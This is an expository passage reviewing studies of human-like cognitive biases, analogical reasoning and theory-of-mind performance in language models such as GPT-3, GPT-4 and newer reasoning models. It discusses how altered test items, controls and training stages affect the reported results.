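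Binz and Schulz also compared GPT-3 with people on more than 13,000 choices between gambles. The largest GPT-3 model chose better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller ones did no better than chance. They then tested GPT-3 for six biases that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky had found in people's choices, and it showed three. Its choices depended on how the options were framed. It preferred guaranteed sums to gambles worth slightly more on average (the certainty effect). It also gave more weight to the difference between a 1 and a 2 per cent chance than to the difference between a 41 and a 42 per cent chance (overweighting).

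GPT-3 did not show the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between losses. Most people would rather have $3,000 for certain than an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. But most would rather take an 80 per cent chance of losing $4,000 than lose $3,000 for certain.

### Intuitive errors grew with size, then vanished

Three reflection questions are too few for a statistical comparison, and any large model has probably been trained on them. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, therefore used 150 new ones, 50 for each of the original three. One set followed the bat-and-ball problem. Another followed a question about machines. For example, if 2 cleaners take 2 hours to clean 2 rooms, 5 cleaners clean 5 rooms in 2 hours, not 5. The third set was about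 doubling. If a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, it half fills the cave after 59 days, not 30.

They added 50 semantic illusions, which are questions with a hidden false assumption. The best known is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer two, although Noah, not Moses, built the ark.

The researchers gave all 200 items to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, at temperature 0. They also recruited 500 people to answer four items each, then excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help, leaving 455. The table shows results on the reflection problems for four of the models and for people, in per cent.

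| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |

Models smaller than GPT-3-curie made the intuitive error less than 5 per cent of the time, because they mostly failed to understand the question. The davinci models, the largest of the GPT-3 family, made it between 70 and 90 per cent of the time. A model has to understand a trick question fairly well to fall for it, so the increase in errors was partly a sign of progress. Even GPT-3-curie's correct answers were mostly accidental, since nearly all were to questions like the one about cleaners, where repeating the most common number gives the right answer.

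Semantic illusions produced a similar pattern. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the intuitive but wrong answer to 72 per cent of them, and people did so for 64 per cent. GPT-3-davinci-003 answered 18 per cent correctly, ChatGPT-3.5 74 per cent and ChatGPT-4 88 per cent. The researchers counted a wrong answer as intuitive only if the model could give the relevant fact when asked separately. For example, one question wrongly placed the Sagrada Família outside Barcelona and asked about its architect. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", they asked it in a fresh session where the church was, and reclassified the answer if it could not give the location.

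The exact rates depend on the items. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that ChatGPT got 79.5 per cent of 200 such tasks right. The published figures for ChatGPT-3.5 work out at about 63 per cent. Research assistants wrote the items for the earlier version, whereas a program generated two of the three kinds of reflection problem for the published one. The earlier version also tested two models from other developers, BLOOM and LLaMA, which gave intuitive answers to 56 and 63 per cent of the tasks respectively, so the rise in intuitive errors was not limited to OpenAI's models.

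### Why did the errors disappear?

Size is unlikely to explain the change from GPT-3-davinci-003 to ChatGPT-3.5. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training GPT-3-davinci-003 further for conversation, so the two models probably have about the same number of parameters.

Post-training changed how the models answer. GPT-3-davinci-003 replied with a phrase or a single sentence, while ChatGPT-3.5 worked through the problem in steps in 97 per cent of its replies and ChatGPT-4 in 85 per cent. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 per cent and its intuitive errors fell from 80 to 29 per cent. But other errors rose from 15 to 43 per cent, because botched calculations replaced many of the intuitive errors.

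The researchers also told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4's share of correct answers fell only from 95 to 88 per cent. Written reasoning therefore accounts for little of the improvement.

Familiarity with the puzzles could account for more. The researchers gave GPT-3-davinci-003 solved examples before each new problem. Its accuracy rose from 2 to 92 per cent on the cleaners type after two examples, from 12 to 92 per cent on the doubling type after seven, and from 0 to 78 per cent on the bat-and-ball type after 30. Each type can be solved with a short recipe, such as "take one day off the total", which ChatGPT-3.5 may have learned from similar puzzles in training.

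No single method solves semantic illusions, since each contains a different mistake, but ChatGPT-3.5 was about four times as likely to spot them as its predecessor, GPT-3-davinci-003. The earlier model already had the knowledge it needed, and asking it to check the question for invalid assumptions tripled its correct answers, from 18 to 54 per cent. The later models probably learned in post-training to question users' assumptions.

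Post-training is therefore the best-supported explanation for the change between these two models. That training may have included reflection problems, but OpenAI has not published the data, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from better judgement or from practice on the puzzles. ChatGPT-4's performance is even harder to explain, because OpenAI has disclosed little about the model's size or training.

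Intuitive answers may also not always be faults. Someone who answers "two" to the question about Moses may have understood what the speaker meant and let the slip pass, as people do in conversation. Hagendorff and colleagues raise this objection themselves, though they note that factual errors are already a serious problem in text from language models.

### When belief interferes with logic

An argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject, but people reason better about believable situations. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested for this content effect in five models and in people, using three kinds of newly written problems.

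In the easiest task, respondents completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models mostly chose the logical ending, "seas are smaller than puddles", and their accuracy did not detectably depend on whether that ending was true.

Syllogisms, the form of the argument about diamonds, were harder. People and all five models did better when an argument's validity matched the believability of its conclusion. They tended to call an argument valid whenever its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and three of the models depended more on the logic. The other two models, Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, did not show this difference. Models also tended to have trouble with the same items as people, and were less confident on problems that took people longer.

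The third task was Wason's card selection task, which Binz and Schulz also used. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, someone must turn over the D and the 7, because a number other than 3 behind the D, or a D behind the 7, would break it. Many people choose D and 3, but nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. The task becomes easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most people then correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

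In the experiment, people did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and they did so only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people. Like people, they did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the difference was only marginally significant in two of the five models.

People and models made different mistakes, however. People tended to pick the cards named in the rule. Models did this less often than people, and more often picked the card that makes the "if" part false, such as the F. The models' mistakes also changed somewhat with the scoring method, and sometimes looked more human under one method. A similar content effect is therefore weak evidence that people and models reason in the same way.

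Other results on Wason's task vary widely. GPT-3 solved the standard version but chose a wrong pair when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in another order. Tang and Kejriwal cite work by Seals and Shalin in which four open models did worse than people and made different mistakes. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were significantly more accurate than people in English, Hebrew and Russian, except for ChatGPT in Russian. Wason's task is among the most famous in psychology, so contamination may account for much of a high score on it. When estimating word frequencies, the same three chatbots still showed the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The strength of the effect varied with the language of the prompt.

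### Do biases come from pre-training or post-training?

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after post-training. To test for the certainty effect, they first offered a choice between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The $4,000 gamble is worth more on average ($800 against $750), and people tend to choose it. The researchers then multiplied both chances by four, so the choice was between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The gamble is still worth more on average, but most people switch to the certain $3,000.

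The bias score is the share of biased choices when the trap is present minus the share when it is absent. If a model picks the $3,000 option 70 per cent of the time without the trap and 90 per cent with it, it scores 0.20. For belief bias, the researchers compared arguments about real things with arguments about made-up words.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
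|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| After post-training (davinci-003) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| After post-training (Flan-T5) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| After post-training (Mistral-Instruct) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score went up, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not significant. Results were more mixed for the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior third option makes people prefer the option it resembles.

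These figures do not show that the original models were rational. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option listed, so its score may be near zero only because it ignored the content of the options. On belief bias, later GPT-3 versions were both more accurate and more biased than the original, much as larger models had become more likely to fall for trick questions. The researchers also scored the original models by comparing the probabilities of possible answers, but scored the others by reading their written replies. They found that this made no difference, but checked only on a small scale.

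Two other studies fit poorly with these results. Binz and Schulz did find a certainty effect in the GPT-3 model they tested, though they used different gambles and a different analysis. Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference in content effects between instruction-tuned models and the others.

Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of pre-training and instruction tuning on bias. They trained two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction collections, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in each of the resulting 12 models. Models should show similar biases to others trained on the same instructions if the instructions created the biases, or to others built from the same pre-trained model if pre-training did.

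Models with the same pre-training were more alike. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are tight and well separated and about 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pre-training, 0.028 by instructions, and 0.014 at random. Llama 2 and Mistral models post-trained by other developers showed the same pattern.

This is decent evidence that pre-training matters more than the choice of instructions, but even 0.104 is a low score. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. OLMo and T5 also differ in network design, so their pre-training text may not be the only cause of the difference.

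The two studies by Itzhak's group are compatible. Pre-training may largely determine which biases a model is prone to, while instruction tuning reveals them by getting the model to answer the question at all. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that pre-training may produce human-like biases because models copy the faulty inferences people have written down. Alternatively, relying on belief may simply help models predict text, since most of what people write is believable. Changing the training text and observing whether the content effects change would decide between these explanations, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

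### Do thirteen biases make a profile?

Tang and Kejriwal conclude from their review that language models show at least 13 human-like heuristics and biases and lack seven others, including the reflection effect. The entries come from these experiments:

| Task | Models | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between gambles | GPT-3 | Framing, certainty effect, overweighting | Reflection effect, isolation effect, magnitude perception |
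| Decoys, lotteries and syllogisms | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, T5, Mistral | Decoy effect, certainty effect, belief bias | None listed |
| Management decisions | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Risk aversion, preference for certainty, heuristic reasoning | None listed |
| Ordering stock before demand is known | GPT-4 | Demand-chasing, risk aversion, loss aversion | Waste aversion, stockout aversion, two others |
| Questions about common heuristics | GPT-3.5 | Anchoring, representativeness and availability, framing, endowment effect | None listed |

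All seven absences come from two experiments, one on GPT-3 and one on GPT-4. In these studies, nobody tested GPT-4 for the reflection effect or GPT-3 for stockout aversion (an excessive fear of running out of goods), so the list does not describe any one model.

A tally like this can also make models look far more biased than they are. Suppose ten models are tested for 20 biases, and each shows two that no other model shows. A reviewer who counts a bias as present when any model shows it will list all 20, even though each model shows only two.

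The count of 13 also depends on how the effects are labelled. The list has separate entries for the certainty effect and a preference for certainty, which overlap, but a single entry for representativeness and availability, which are different heuristics. Some entries would change with a different model. Anchoring is listed because of an experiment with GPT-3.5, but *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no anchoring in GPT-3. It did find four other effects known from people, such as priming.

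The review's second tally, on reasoning, has similar problems. It classifies Lampinen and colleagues' experiments as abductive reasoning (inferring the most plausible explanation), although all three tasks involve deduction. In the same table, GPT-4 avoids the heuristic answers that earlier models gave on reflection and Linda problems, so even a result on a single task may not hold for later models.

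The tally is useful as a list of biases to test for. To profile a model's biases, researchers have to give it the whole set of tests under the same conditions, as Itzhak and colleagues did with 32 biases. They also have to repeat the tests on other models before they generalise.

### Do reasoning models still have biases?

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote in *Machine Psychology* (2024) that human-like biases had largely disappeared from the latest models. Later studies support this claim for problems with a correct answer that a model can calculate, but support it much less for other decisions.

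In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100. They varied the order of the options, described them as gains or losses, and asked for different kinds of explanation. Sometimes they replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes. They compared each set of choices with those of an ideal player who always takes the option worth most on average.

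The models fell into two groups. Leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost like the ideal player, with correlations of 0.86 or higher, and framing and order hardly affected them. Leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5 and were sensitive to both order and framing, and more sensitive to framing than people were. Replacing odds with past outcomes changed the conversational models' choices considerably and the reasoning models' choices much less.

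Neither group closely resembled people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave answers that correlated most strongly with people's, at 0.42. People's answers correlated with the ideal player's at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from ideal play.

Ge and colleagues think that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between the conversational models and the reasoning models. For example, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 behaved like the conversational models, while the mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models. This comparison is suggestive, but the whole experiment used only variations of three pairs of gambles.

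Mathematical skill helps only if a model treats the decision as a mathematical problem. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found framing effects in many realistic scenarios, especially military and sporting ones, but none when the same kind of choice was stated in purely mathematical terms. In a scenario about changing careers, framing shifted all the models' choices in the opposite direction from people's. Of the models tested, a reasoning version of Claude was most strongly influenced by the scenario's subject.

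Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning reduces bias in such everyday decisions. The experiment covered seven models from four families, with 30 management scenarios for six biases and 12,350 queries in all. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a trap, and the model answered on a scale of n options. Kraishan scored the bias as

s = k × (average answer with the trap − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

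where k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If an anchor raises the average answer on an 11-point scale from 5 to 7, the score is 0.2.

Kraishan found that reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Their average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.031 larger, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.157). Bias also did not reliably fall when a model reasoned for longer. Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly went in the human direction. Framing reliably went in the opposite direction, and confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan) leaned in that opposite direction in all seven models. Kraishan found no availability effect.

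Testing only whether a bias is present would miss these reversals. A model that moves away from the human answer when the wording changes is still reacting to something irrelevant, so it is neither rational nor human-like. Kraishan's figures for single biases are uncertain, though, because each rests on only five scenarios. The experiment also can't show what much longer reasoning would do, because GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens per answer whether Kraishan allowed it 1,024 or 8,192.

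Both 2026 experiments tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Framing hardly affected their choices between gambles, but in the management scenarios all seven models' answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's. The most likely reason is that models can calculate the expected value of a gamble but usually not that of a management decision. Kraishan also cites work by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were less affected by framing than other models but no less affected by other biases.

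Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering may reduce anchoring more than longer reasoning does. When Kraishan tested this instruction, anchoring fell in all five scenarios, although with so few scenarios the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

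## Do successes on analogy and belief-tracking tests survive when the items are altered?

GPT-3 solved the cab problem, but after small changes to the wording it gave answers that almost no person would give. Researchers have also altered items to test the more ambitious claims that language models can reason by analogy and keep track of what people believe. In both cases, a team reported that the ability had emerged without training for it, critics altered the items and saw the models fail, and the first team replied that the altered items also tested something else.

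*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as addition in base nine, where 5 + 6 is written as 12 (one nine and two ones). A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in base nine as in base ten, but one that relies on familiar sums should do much worse. The four models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions, so their abilities seemed partly general and partly tied to familiar conditions.

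As with new versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle, a drop in score supports this conclusion only if the altered item measures the same construct, does not add a second task, and does not also lead to mistakes by people who have the ability.

### Letter strings and number grids

In a letter-string problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet. In harder versions, the second string differs more from the first. For example, i i j j k k l l becomes i i j j k k m m.

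A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid with one empty cell. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 followed by a blank, the digits in each row rise by one, so the missing digit is 6. If the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 followed by a blank, every row contains the same three digits, so the missing digit is 5. Harder grids combine up to three rules. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, based these grids on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a shape-based test that psychologists use to measure how well people reason about new problems.

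Webb and colleagues gave the grids to GPT-3 and 40 students, and the letter strings to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on both. On the grids, its odds of writing the correct answer were 1.88 times the students' odds, equivalent to, for example, 80 per cent correct compared with 68. On the letter strings, the ratio was 1.76. Some students still beat GPT-3, and one solved every grid.

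GPT-3 also tended to struggle with the same kinds of problem as the students. Its accuracy across problem types correlated with theirs at 0.39 on the digit matrices and 0.70 on the letter strings. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an emergent ability to reason by analogy without any training on these tasks. They had invented the digit matrices for the study, so those exact problems could not have been in its training data, but letter-string problems had long been on the web.

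### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have learned letter-string problems from its training text. They shuffled the alphabet so that it began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a and printed it above each problem. They also widened the step from one letter to two. If x y l k changes to x y l b, then t n j r changes to t n j a, because a comes two places after r in the shuffled order.

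The 121 students in this study did about as well on the altered problems as on the ordinary ones, but GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10 per cent on four of the six problem types. It did roughly as well as before on the other two, which required only deleting a repeated letter or putting the given letters in order. GPT-3 seems to have had trouble mainly when it had to find a new letter in the unfamiliar alphabet.

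In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people and GPT models on 28 alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters moved, and on alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 per cent across all alphabets, including the normal one. GPT-3 averaged 49 per cent, GPT-3.5 35 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. People's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply on the altered ones, most of all with symbols.

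The contrast between people and GPT-3 is much weaker on harder problems. When the second string had one added complication, such as doubled letters or reversed order, people got 36 per cent right and GPT-3 got 33 per cent. GPT-3's figure leaves out the symbol alphabets, which people also found hard at this level. So these alterations can also lower people's scores, though people cope with an unfamiliar alphabet when the rest of the problem is easy.

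### Analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting. To find the letter two places after r, the solver has to locate r in the shuffled list and count from there. Language models are known to count badly, so a model might work out the rule and still give the wrong letter.

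To test this, they gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. GPT-4 used programs to turn letters into position numbers, although nobody had told it to. In one problem, q a h v changed to q a h m. The positions went from 12, 13, 14 and 15 to 12, 13, 14 and 17, so GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places. It then correctly changed k w b f to k w b t.

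With the help of code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) reports that the 97 people who took the two-letter version averaged 51.5 per cent. Overall, GPT-4 with code did not differ significantly from people, but GPT-4 without code did much worse.

Many of GPT-4's errors were also reasonable. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet. Swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result, so a solver who applies that swap to the next string gets a wrong answer from a rule that fits the example. Such rules accounted for 46 per cent of GPT-4's errors and 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

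This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find many of the rules, but weaker evidence that counting was the whole problem. GPT-4 could write out its reasoning before answering when it used code, but had to answer immediately and without explanation when it didn't, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning rather than the programs. Lewis and Mitchell also found that models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a shuffled alphabet. Problems with one-letter steps often require little more than that, so poor counting explains failures on them less well than failures on problems with two-letter steps.

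It is also unclear how much the alteration lowers people's scores. Hodel and West's students did well on two-letter steps, but the people Webb and colleagues recruited online failed about half the time. At most, the results with shuffled alphabets show that GPT-3 could apply its skill less widely than its score on ordinary letters suggested, not that it had no ability to see analogies.

Lewis and Mitchell also moved the blank in the digit matrices from the bottom right to a random cell. This leaves the rules unchanged and requires no counting, so the counting explanation doesn't cover it either. In a separate version, they replaced the digits with symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

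| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Of the two alterations that hurt the models, moving the blank is the better test. People did slightly better with the blank elsewhere, and GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine cases when asked. GPT-3.5 identified six, so it may have partly misread the format. The models probably did worse because filling the last cell resembles continuing a text, while filling an earlier cell requires working back from later digits. The models also had to answer as briefly as possible. But swapping digits for symbols made almost no difference, which is evidence against the models having simply memorised number sequences.

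### Do newer models still fail on shuffled alphabets?

The best ones no longer do. In November 2026 Long and colleagues gave five models the shuffled-alphabet problems that Webb and colleagues had used in their reply, with 600 problems for each step size. The table also includes the earlier results for comparison.

| | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
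| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4 with code (2024) | 67 | 50 |
| People (2024) | not given | 51.5 |

Four of the five models beat the human average on two-letter steps, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes. It scored 89 per cent on one-letter steps even at its lowest reasoning setting. Long and colleagues do not report whether any of the models could run code, so the results do not show how much counting matters. They also used a single alphabet from a published set of problems, which may have been in the newer models' training data.

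The weaker models' errors were concentrated in certain types of problem. When asked to repair a sequence that had two-letter steps and one wrong letter, Qwen3.8-27B was right 3 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3 7 per cent. On this type of problem, among others, GPT-4 had often followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example. The newer models may have done the same, and exact-match scoring would mark those answers wrong.

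High scores on letter strings also don't necessarily carry over to less similar material. *ARCANA* (2026) tests analogies between real objects or physical events and patterns in a grid of cells. People solved these problems reliably, but a range of language models did distinctly worse. Guiding the models through a reflection procedure helped them solve several problems they had failed.

### Stories about false beliefs

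Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with a story about someone who holds a false belief. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside it and reads the label. Sam will expect chocolate, and a child who answers "popcorn" has not separated what Sam knows from what the child knows. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. When John comes back, he will look for the cat in the basket.

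Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested a series of models on 40 stories of these two kinds. A GPT-3 model from 2020 solved about 40 per cent of them, roughly the level of children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, comparable to six-year-olds. Kosinski argued that nobody had trained the models to do this, and that a model might come to track beliefs as a by-product of learning to predict written language well, because that language often describes people who believe different things.

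A model could pass every false-belief story by assuming that the character is always wrong, or by repeating whatever the label says. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore revised the stories and added three control versions of each, in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells Sam what the bag contains and Sam believes it. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four versions, making eight. Each version came with two questions, one about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solved the task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly.

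The controls greatly lowered the older models' scores. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90 per cent of the tasks at first, 60 per cent after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20 per cent after he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 per cent. The journal version (2024) compares GPT-4's result with that of six-year-old children.

That comparison is loose, because the children's average comes from 178 earlier studies with more lenient scoring. The strict rule, which requires all 16 answers to be right, also makes the gap between the models look larger. If every question had the same chance of a correct answer and errors were independent, a model that solved 20 per cent of tasks would be getting 90.4 per cent of questions right, since 0.904^16 ≈ 0.20. A model that solved 75 per cent would be getting 98.2 per cent right. The errors are probably not independent, but this is the same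 effect that produced steep curves under exact match.

### A transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on eight altered stories after the first version of Kosinski's paper came out. The alterations were meant to be trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. In every case, the model's most probable answer was still the one that would have been correct in the original story. The table gives the probability of that answer when the model completed a sentence about what the character believes or thinks. It also lists what else each alteration might demand of the model.

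| Alteration | Probability of the old answer | Another possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | Understanding that Sam can see the popcorn through the plastic |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | Sam has no good reason to expect either food |
| A friend has told Sam the truth | 97% | Weighing the friend's word against a label Sam reads later |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | Little beyond following the story |
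| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | Understanding that John can see the cat |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | Working out what John can see from where things are |
| Mark phones John before moving the cat | 97% | The story still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | The story says that neither man knows what happened while they were away |

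Most of these stories require the reader to work out what someone believes, so they still test belief-tracking. The story in which Sam wrote the label is a strong test because nothing else in it is difficult. The one in which Sam cannot read is weaker, since neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate" is a good answer. The two stories about what John and Mark know contain a sentence that a careful reader might find misleading.

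GPT-3.5's answers also changed with the prompt. In the story with the transparent bag, it gave a 95 per cent probability to Sam believing that the bag contained chocolate. But when it completed "She loves eating" after a sentence about Sam's delight at finding the bag, it gave popcorn 58 per cent and chocolate 36 per cent. Adding a space to the story made chocolate more probable again.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly but gets 213 × 261 completely wrong, the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers, not that it learned to multiply with 99 per cent accuracy. On this view, a test can be valid for people but poor evidence about a machine, because the two may reach the same answer in different ways.

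Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures cannot show how often a model succeeds. He also argued that a model might fail the story with the transparent bag because it does not understand transparency, just as poor children failed an intelligence test item because they had never heard of a regatta.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested the transparency explanation by changing the story in small steps. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This supports Kosinski's reply for that story, but the failure still counts partly against the models. Working out what people know from what they can see is an ordinary part of tracking beliefs, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.

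Kosinski's revised results largely agree with Ullman's on GPT-3-davinci-003. The controls in which Sam looks into the bag or hears the truth from a cousin are much like Ullman's alterations, and adding the controls cut that model's score from 60 to 20 per cent. GPT-4 passed most of the controls. The earlier model's failures are therefore good evidence against the claim that theory of mind had emerged in it, but the same conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for later models.

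### People fail some of the altered stories too

Neither Kosinski nor Ullman gave their stories to people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, tested 1,907 people, of whom 757 answered altered false-belief stories like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly on these stories, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations, so at least some of the changes were evidently not trivial. It is unclear whether people and models failed for the same reason, since either might have followed the familiar plot or overlooked a physical detail such as a transparent box.

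People, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all scored close to 100 per cent on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones. Strachan and colleagues then used four other tests, each with about 50 people. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining strange stories. It did worse only on a test of faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it.

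In one faux pas story, Jill puts up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 usually explained why Jill would be hurt but then said the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of the GPT models' 349 wrong answers were that the speaker did know. Llama 2, otherwise the weakest model, gave the expected answer almost every time and outscored people.

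When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every question correctly. It could evidently make the inference but had not asserted it under the original wording. The new wording tests the same ability but removes a different obstacle, the need to state as fact something the story only implies.

The correct answer to the new question was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that assumed ignorance in every story would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither, and tested 900 more people. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to fit the version. Llama 2 answered no differently when the remark suggested knowledge than when it suggested neither. It also said in every version that someone had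 made an offensive remark.

Llama 2 therefore appeared superior largely because of a response bias, while GPT-4's apparent failure came from caution. A single test without controls would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. GPT-4 still did not answer exactly as people do. When the remark suggested neither knowledge nor ignorance, it declined to choose in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

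The controls rule out simple biases, but models could still reach the right answer in other ways. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend following researchers who study animals and young children, by building up evidence from many tests and ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, for the mechanism behind their success on false-belief tests. They found a set of components that track whether a representation, such as a belief, differs from the current state of the world. The components showed the same pattern for out-of-date photographs, such as one taken before someone moved the cat, which involve no one's mind. The models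 may also have other components specific to beliefs, but part of their success comes from a general ability to detect mismatches. This mechanism could be part of theory of mind if the term means predicting what a misinformed person will do, but passing a false-belief test isn't enough to show a special capacity for thinking about minds.

### Predicting what someone will do, and acting on it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind leave out what matters most in practice, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to another person. They call this functional theory of mind, and they call the ability to predict the person's behaviour literal theory of mind. In people, testing literal theory of mind is often enough, because psychologists expect someone who predicts a partner's next move to use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that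 researchers cannot assume this of a language model.

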